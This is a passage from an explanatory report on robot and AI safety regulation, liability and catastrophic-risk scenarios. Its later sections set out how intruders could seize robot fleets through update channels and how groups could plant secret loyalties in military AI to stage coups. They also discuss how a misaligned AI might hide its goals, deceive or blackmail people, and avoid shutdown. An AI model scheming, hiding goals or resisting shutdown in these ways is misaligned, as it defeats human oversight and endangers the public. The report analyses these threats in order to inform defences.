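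Machine-learning systems that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" are an exception, and an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, must assess them. A network that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly fits this description, but it is less clear whether a network fits if engineers train it once and then freeze it. The law firm Gowling WLG, in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), reads the rule as covering any machinery that uses machine learning for safety. Industry associations asked for the independent checks to start at least two years after the Commission finishes its guidance on the subject, but the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay.

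The October update may not have required a new assessment. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and must assess the machine again. But a change counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates or increases a danger that calls for certain new protective measures. So a manufacturer's own planned update does not count, however much it alters the robot's behaviour. The manufacturer must still correct any robot that no longer meets the safety requirements. If a contractor had reprogrammed the robot to drive faster, so that it needed new guards and changes to its safety controls, the contractor would have had to assess it.

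Stricter rules on training data, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents should apply to an update after August 2028, but only if the network is a "safety component". Lawmakers clarified in July that this term excludes AI meant solely for convenience or better performance. Social Europe warns that any further narrowing could exclude AI-supported braking. The current definition covers systems meant to prevent injuries and those whose failure endangers people, so a network that detects people in the robot's path should qualify.

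### Who must oversee it

The Machinery Regulation requires a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines where relevant. A supervisor, who may be elsewhere, receives information and alerts from the machine and can stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not run when this function is off. The machine must also protect people without the supervisor's help, either by staying in an enclosed area or by detecting anyone nearby.

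This puts a human on the loop, but it has the same weakness as Waymo's remote assistance. A robot that has labelled a worker as a box may not detect any danger to report. The employer has separate duties under workplace safety law to assess risks and train staff.

The regulation is also relevant to strain injuries like those at Amazon's robotic warehouses, because its instructions to designers include avoiding "a machine-determined work rate". However, it governs how manufacturers design machines, not the quotas managers set. The AI Act may help more with quotas, since its list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors workers' performance or assigns tasks based on their individual behaviour.

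### Who pays, and what the worker must prove

In Germany, statutory accident insurance would normally pay for the worker's treatment and part of her lost earnings, and the insurer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The worker herself could claim for other losses, such as pain and suffering.

The Product Liability Directive expressly treats software and AI as products, as Mondaq's *When AI Gets A Body* notes. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under rules from 1985. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. It can usually avoid liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control. If another company supplied a faulty network, an injured worker can claim from that company too.

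She must prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. Courts must presume a defect in three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to
- the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury
- the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

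Data from the whole fleet could help her. Suppose that robots of this model injured $r_0 = 1$ worker per million operating hours before the update and $r_1 = 4$ after it. If nothing else changed, the share of later injuries that would not have happened with the old software is

$$\frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1} = \frac{4 - 1}{4} = 0.75$$

so the update probably caused hers. If the rate had risen only to 1.5, the share would be a third, and she would need other evidence. Either way, the manufacturer has the data and she does not.

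Social Europe describes a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a person and leaves no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. The Machinery Regulation does require manufacturers to make sure that machines keep a log of safety software versions for five years and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. But these records are only for authorities to check compliance, and the regulation gives workers no right to see them. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence under the liability directive, but the worker has three years to sue, and the decision data may be gone by then.

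### Weapons, cars and drones

The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and machines designed for the military or police, and the AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Neither would apply to a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia, which would instead fall under the laws of war and any treaty that results from the Geneva talks.

The Machinery Regulation does not cover cars because they have their own approval system, in which an authority must approve a model before the manufacturer can sell it. A robotaxi is still a product, so a pedestrian injured by a defective one can seek compensation under the liability directive.

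Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embodied AI* that German traffic law still treats the human in a level 3 car as its driver. The "keeper" of a level 4 car, who is much like an owner, is liable for injuries even when not at fault. They object that these rules do not reflect how the manufacturer, software supplier, operator and owner share control. That is a fair criticism of how the law assigns responsibility, but the keeper rule helps an injured pedestrian by providing one obvious party to claim from.

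The EU requires a remote pilot to take responsibility for every civilian drone flight, even if the drone navigates by itself. According to Perlo and colleagues, national authorities often accept the pilot's own declaration that a flight poses little danger to people nearby.

### Britain's answerable company

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can be authorised as self-driving only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. This company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is called the authorised self-driving entity. The car must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally responsible for its driving. If it runs a red light, the authorities can fine the company or order it to fix the problem. A journey without anyone on board who could take over also needs a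 licensed operator.

Under a separate law from 2018, if a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident but does not have to prove that its software was defective, which makes the claim easier to prove than the German warehouse worker's.

The Act also makes it a crime for the responsible company to give false safety information or withhold information that matters for safety. Incomplete crash reports like Cruise's could fall under this offence. However, the Act would not have protected the operator in Tempe, because a test car that needs constant supervision cannot qualify as self-driving.

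Most of this scheme depends on regulations that ministers have to write. In June 2025 the British government said it would allow small pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the Act's main provisions are not yet in force.

Warehouse robots are outside the Act. Great Britain has its own machinery rules, and the government has been consulting on how to respond to the EU's new regulation. In Northern Ireland, the EU's coming AI requirements for machinery will apply directly, according to a memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. The same robot could therefore be subject to different rules in Northern Ireland and Great Britain.

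### The gaps that Perlo and colleagues found

Perlo and colleagues reviewed American, British and EU policies on industrial robots, self-driving cars and software agents. They rated how well these policies cover 12 kinds of risk, from accidents to the loss of jobs. For five of them, they found a serious lack of rules for all three technologies. These were job losses, inequality, concentration of power, emotional attachment to machines and wider changes to society. Physical harm was among the better-covered risks, but they identified three gaps in the rules on safety:

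- Certification suits machines with a defined place and task. No adequate process exists for a robot that might work in a home one day and a school the next.
- There are few reliable tests of how safely such robots behave, and no law requires them.
- Rules on monitoring robots in use are vague. The Machinery Regulation requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct an autonomous machine, but not who must do so or how.

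The case for a gap in certification is the most convincing. The Machinery Regulation requires a robot to stay within its "defined task and movement space". That rule suits a warehouse vehicle, but it is hard to apply to a robot that people buy because it can attempt almost any task.

Some of the paper's other criticisms are weaker or out of date. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping data, and the Machinery Regulation sets a minimum of one year. The paper calls these rules contradictory, but a manufacturer that keeps the data for a year complies with both. The paper also criticises overlap between the two laws, much of which the 2026 amendments have removed. It also makes machinery assessment sound stricter than it is by suggesting that independent evaluators test machines in general.

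### Whether the rules come too late

Liu argues that rules lag behind deployment, drawing on an older dilemma. A technology is easiest to regulate before anyone knows its effects, but by the time they are clear, it may be too widespread to change easily. Liu divides the delay into three parts: the time officials take to see what is happening, the time institutions take to act, and the time help takes to reach the people affected. Liu considers this lag the biggest risk because it allows every other harm to grow.

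The European timetable partly supports this. The EU adopted the Machinery Regulation in June 2023, three and a half years before it applies, whereas Waymo changed the software in every affected car in 12 days. But long lead times also let manufacturers redesign their products and testing organisations prepare. Liu accepts that existing laws cover much of the danger, and that the cost of buying, certifying and installing robots may slow their spread. The article's figures are mainly for conventional industrial robots, so they are weak evidence that general-purpose robots are already outpacing the law.

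Liu proposes that companies report where they use such robots and which tasks the machines take over. This would help regulators calculate injury rates.

### The case for sector rules and liability

Others would rather rely on existing sector rules and liability. A robot arm that can crush someone is dangerous whether a simple program or an AI model controls it, and machinery specialists know how to guard against that. Separate AI rules can also duplicate work. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Liability also covers new kinds of machine before lawmakers describe them.

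EU lawmakers accepted part of this argument in July. Besides moving machinery, they told the Commission to limit AI Act duties where product laws already protect people equally well. But they did not accept that the existing machinery rules were enough, since they ordered new AI requirements for them. They justified AI-specific rules by citing risks such as unpredictable behaviour and poor reliability.

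How well liability prevents injuries depends on how often victims can prove their claims. Suppose that an extra test of an update costs €200,000 and would prevent ten injuries, each causing €50,000 of harm. The test is worth doing because it avoids €500,000 of harm. But if only a share $q$ of victims would win compensation, a manufacturer that considers only its own costs will run the test when

$$500{,}000\,q > 200{,}000$$

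or when $q$ is above 40%. The directive's presumptions should raise that share, though nobody will know by how much until courts have applied them. A required test does not depend on $q$, but it helps only if regulators know which test to require.

Liability works best for injuries like the broken leg, where one machine hurts one person at a known moment. It works less well for strain that builds up over months of working beside a fast line of robots, because the worker may not be able to show which machine or manager caused it. It also does little about a stalled fleet that makes thousands of people late, since the directive does not cover purely financial losses and few people would sue over an hour in traffic.

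## How local failures could become a catastrophe

Driverless cars, surgical robots and factory arms have mostly harmed people one or a few at a time, and courts and regulators are used to harm on that scale. To damage a whole country, a person or an AI system would have to use many machines for the same harmful purpose. Hackers might take over a fleet through the connection its maker uses to control or update it. A small group might use autonomous weapons to seize power when human soldiers would refuse to help. An AI system might also take over machines itself to pursue goals its developers never intended.

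Nobody has yet done any of this. Each case would require a person or program to pursue the harm deliberately, whereas most of the failures on roads and in hospitals and warehouses were mistakes. Accidents can also grow large, when a shared fault stops a fleet or two automated forces fire on each other, but repeated mistakes such as illegally passing school buses would not add up to a coup.

### Seizing a fleet through its updates

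Waymo took 12 days to change the software in about 3,000 cars after some of them had passed school buses. Intruders who controlled an update channel like Waymo's could change the software in every car without breaking into each one. They would have to get through four steps.

| Step | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Break in | The maker's servers, staff accounts or machines have a weakness that the intruders can find |
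| Reach many machines | The machines share keys, software or servers, and accept the false command |
| Do harm | The machines are fast, heavy or numerous enough, and no separate safety controller stops them |
| Keep control | The operator cannot shut the intruders out or stop the machines in time |

Researchers have shown that the first two steps are possible. In 2015, two researchers used a Jeep's mobile connection to disable its transmission on a highway, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) surveys research relevant to the security of four-legged robots, which companies and armies use for inspection and reconnaissance. It describes one maker whose whole fleet shared a weakness in its login credentials, and an attack that could spread from robot to robot. Robots from the same maker also kept a constant connection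 to its servers, which attackers might be able to exploit and operators might not know about. Only 15 of the survey's roughly 130 sources tested security on four-legged robots, and most of the rest dealt with other machines, such as cars and drones.

The harm a seized machine can do depends largely on its weight and speed. A 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres a second has 225 joules of kinetic energy, which Sabouri considers enough to injure someone severely. A two-tonne car at 50 km/h has over 800 times as much. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a 2025 RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, describes a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Drones and vehicles strike fuel stores while other driverless vehicles block the roads that emergency crews need. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of American container shipping.

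Such an attack would be over quickly, so the operator's reaction time matters a great deal. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes security researcher Florian Roth, who observes that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a system offline can still take an hour. A hijacked car could cross most cities in that time. A small robot maker might once have relied on being obscure, but Roth argues that obscurity no longer protects anyone, because cheap AI agents can examine targets that skilled human hackers never had time for.

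Attackers have already used AI agents in numerous intrusions at government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The agents exploit the same weaknesses by the same methods as human hackers, but faster and against more targets. According to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*, the FBI warned on 5 December that people play only a limited part in such campaigns, which have been under way since at least October.

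The closest recorded attacks to the seizure of a robot fleet targeted industrial controllers, the small computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. Edwards (2026), in *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs*, reports that intruders linked to Iran disrupted controllers in several American infrastructure sectors and caused financial losses. According to TechRadar, a later official advisory warned that AI-generated scripts were sharply reducing the skill and time such attacks require. Intruders can therefore already interfere with physical equipment through a network. However, a water pump cannot be driven into people as a car can, and none of the warnings describes a seized fleet of cars or drones.

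### Why fleets are hard to seize, and hard to stop

An intruder who can control one maker's machines usually cannot control another's. Even among its own robots, Boston Dynamics gives each Spot a separate cryptographic key, so a key stolen from one should not work on the others.

Suppose a country has a million robots, and intruders have a 5% chance each year of breaking into any one maker's channel. If a single company made all the robots, there is a 5% chance of losing the whole million. If ten companies made 100,000 each and the break-ins are independent, the chance of losing at least one fleet rises to

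$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

but the chance of losing all ten falls to about one in ten trillion. The expected loss is 50,000 robots a year in both cases. Having many makers therefore makes a national disaster much less likely and a smaller one more likely. The benefit shrinks if the makers share a supplier. Russian attack drones and the drone in the Swedish trial, for example, used computers from the same Nvidia family.

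A government probably could not stop a seized fleet quickly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which 50 people, 17 of them current or former government officials, played in four groups. In the scenario, an attack through vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players had to advise the president. All four groups questioned whether the United States could shut down such machines on a wide scale, and they wanted a way to stop only the most dangerous ones.

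Participants in the exercise also could not choose a response without knowing who was responsible. They wanted to prepare for war if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to contain the AI system if it had acted by itself, and they saw no way to do both. The exercise gives some evidence of how unprepared officials would be, but none of how likely such an attack is, because its designers scripted the attack to succeed.

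Vermeer and colleagues suggest letting robots receive updates only while they are standing still and plugged into an authorised charging station. This would cost a robotaxi company fairly little if its cars already return to depots to charge. It would not help if intruders altered the update before the company sent it out. The RAND researchers also want designers to leave out any ability a robot does not need, since a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less than a hacked humanoid. This would help less with cars and large drones, which need their speed and weight to be useful.

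A protected link that lets people stop a robot remotely would help too, but intruders might also get in through it. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a laboratory for robot safety, point out that permanent connections for control and updates are a security risk. Without them, shutting down a fleet might mean sending people to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. One compromise is a link that can only stop the robot. Intruders could still use it to halt every car in a city, as happened to about 100 cars in Wuhan, but not to steer one.

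### Taking power without soldiers

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow and wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament. The units refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check. People who seize power have always needed many others to fight for them and then to run the country. If AI systems can do that work, a few people could seize and hold power without that human support.

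For a coup that relies on machines, the argument has four steps:

1. The armed forces hand enough of their work to machines that the machines could defeat or deter the remaining human units.
2. The machines obey a small group even when its orders are unlawful.
3. The group acts before courts, the legislature or other units can stop it.
4. Machines take over from the police and officials who might otherwise resist or go on strike.

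Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which a small group could gain this much control. A head of government could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to the leader instead of the law. Someone at a developer could build a secret loyalty into a model that armed forces later adopt. A few people could also keep exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The third way depends least on robots, since software alone might give the group enough of an advantage.

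Alt and colleagues make the same point about numbers: with enough automation, the people who must agree to a coup fall from thousands to a few at the top. Secrecy also becomes easier. If each person who knows about a plot has a 1% chance of reporting it, a plot with $n$ members stays secret with probability

$$0.99^n$$

which is about 5% for 300 people and 95% for five. Real conspirators influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a small group is plainly easier to keep quiet.

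The evidence for the first step is only partial. Russia and Ukraine have tested drones that need no pilot, and the White House has ordered the American armed forces to adopt AI faster. But a drone that explodes on impact cannot hold a television station or keep a crowd out of a ministry. That would take large numbers of machines that can occupy and police a place, which armies do not have yet. Plotters might not need to automate a whole army, however, because small forces have carried out successful coups when other units stood aside.

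Machines might also make coups harder. In many coups, soldiers have obeyed the plotters out of loyalty or fear, or because they believed their officers. A machine built to refuse unlawful orders could not be bribed or frightened into obeying. Its reliability would depend largely on who writes its rules, who can change them in an update, and whether it can recognise an unlawful order in the confusion of a crisis. If it refused a lawful order by mistake, it could leave a legitimate government undefended.

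Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and outsiders to audit them for secret loyalties. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic suggests that governments may resist training models to refuse. A supplier whose military model refused to take part in a coup might also be accused of manipulating its product, unless the government had asked for that restriction. Auditors may never detect a loyalty that affects a model's behaviour only in one rare situation.

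They also propose that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Using several suppliers protects against a secret loyalty planted at one company, but not against a president who commands every supplier's machines. Dividing command protects against that, though it could slow the response to a real attack. Legislatures and courts would need enough technical staff to check that command was really divided.

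Plotters who chose machines to avoid relying on people would have few people left to monitor the machines. If the AI had goals its developers had not intended, the plotters might lose the power they had just seized.

### Whether a hostile AI would need robots

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. To take power, it would need to have a goal that human control blocked, hide that goal from its developers, obtain physical means and keep people from switching it off. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that developers have already seen that models can scheme and deceive. This makes it more plausible that a system could hide its goal, but does not show that any model has the goal of gaining power. People who take the danger seriously disagree most about the physical means.

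One view is that an AI could outlast people only if robots could do the work people do now, including making and repairing robots. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people supply all three. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes a RAND report's judgment that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" if enough people died.

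Suppose a robot breaks down once in 1,000 hours of work on average. If a million of them work around the clock with nobody to repair them, the number still running after $t$ hours is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times e^{-t/1000}$$

which leaves about 12,500 after six months. To keep its numbers up, each robot would have to help make or repair at least one replacement before it failed, and that includes a share of the mining, power generation and chip-making that a replacement requires. Today's robots are nowhere near this.

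The opposing view is that an AI could do without robots because there are plenty of people it could hire online, deceive about the purpose of their work or blackmail. The RAND team itself treated human help and capable robots as alternatives for the physical steps of an attack. Helpers might report something suspicious, but a driver who delivers a sealed box or a technician who replaces a server doesn't have to know about the attack.

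The two views are partly about different questions. An AI that wanted to rule would have good reason to keep people running the power stations. It would need robots only if it wanted to survive without people. Conquerors rarely need to kill most of a population. In May 1940 the Dutch army surrendered after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht. The people killed in Rotterdam were a tiny fraction of the country's nine million. Existing drones and vehicles could still help an AI threaten opponents in the meantime, and Scout AI's demonstration showed that general-purpose models can already run such machines on a short mission.

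### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined the most extreme outcome, human extinction. Vermeer and two colleagues hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this using three known dangers. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

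| Danger | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The team found no plausible way | People are too numerous and too widely spread |
| Engineered pathogens | The team could not rule it out | Isolated communities would have to die too |
| Powerful greenhouse gases | Yes, in principle | Somebody would have to hide production on a huge scale |

The figures behind the table show that extinction is a demanding test. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought that a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. Some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. The greenhouse gases came closest to disproving the hypothesis, though the team was unsure how an AI would get them produced.

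The team concluded that, in all three scenarios, the AI could cause extinction only if it had that goal, controlled the relevant physical systems, could persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and could keep operating after people were gone.

A list of four requirements can make the danger look smaller than it is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a future system has a 20% chance of meeting each one. If the four are independent, the chance that it meets all of them is

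$$0.2^4 = 0.0016$$

or one in 625. If a single advance in AI would supply all four together, the chance stays at 20%. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, since a system skilled enough to run factories would probably also be good at persuasion, but neither skill would give it the goal of killing everyone.

The study has two larger limits. It covered three known dangers, so it cannot rule out one that nobody has thought of. It also considered only extinction, which leaves out a nuclear war that killed billions, or permanent rule by an AI that let most people live. The researchers noted that an attacker might combine several methods, and that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

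Vermeer concluded that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and that the danger does not justify halting AI development, given its benefits. He prefers measures that would help whatever the cause of a catastrophe, such as reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and funding AI safety research.

### The sceptical case

Much everyday evidence supports the sceptics. Machines that seem independent rely constantly on people. During San Francisco's blackout, Waymo's cars waited at junctions for people to respond, and crews had to retrieve dozens of them. Somebody has to recharge an electric car with a range of 400 km after eight hours at 50 km/h. Most of the five million industrial robots in factories are fixed in place, and many of Amazon's vehicles work behind fences on floors built for them.

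The robots' dependence on people for power and repairs is a strong argument against a takeover that lasts without human help, but a weaker one against the other dangers. Intruders who seized a fleet could do most of their damage before the batteries ran down. The leaders of a coup would probably have mechanics and fuel crews, since people who would never fire on a crowd might still repair a vehicle. Those crews could refuse to work, but they might not learn what the machines were doing until the coup was over.

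The harm from machines' own decisions has so far stayed local, as sceptics can also point out. That record is reassuring about ordinary faults, which would have shown up many times by now, but much less reassuring about rare events. A short clean record is compatible with a high risk, as with the gallbladder robot's eight successes. Even if the chance of a seizure were 26% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of going ten years without one. The past is also a poor guide if fleets are growing and attackers are getting faster.

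Vermeer and colleagues accept much of the sceptical case. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they think existing security practice could contain those risks if companies applied it properly. The maker whose whole fleet shared a weakness had not applied it properly. They want governments to set security requirements now, while engineers can still change designs cheaply. Some participants in the RAND exercise suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots, which would be much easier to do before millions of robots are in use.
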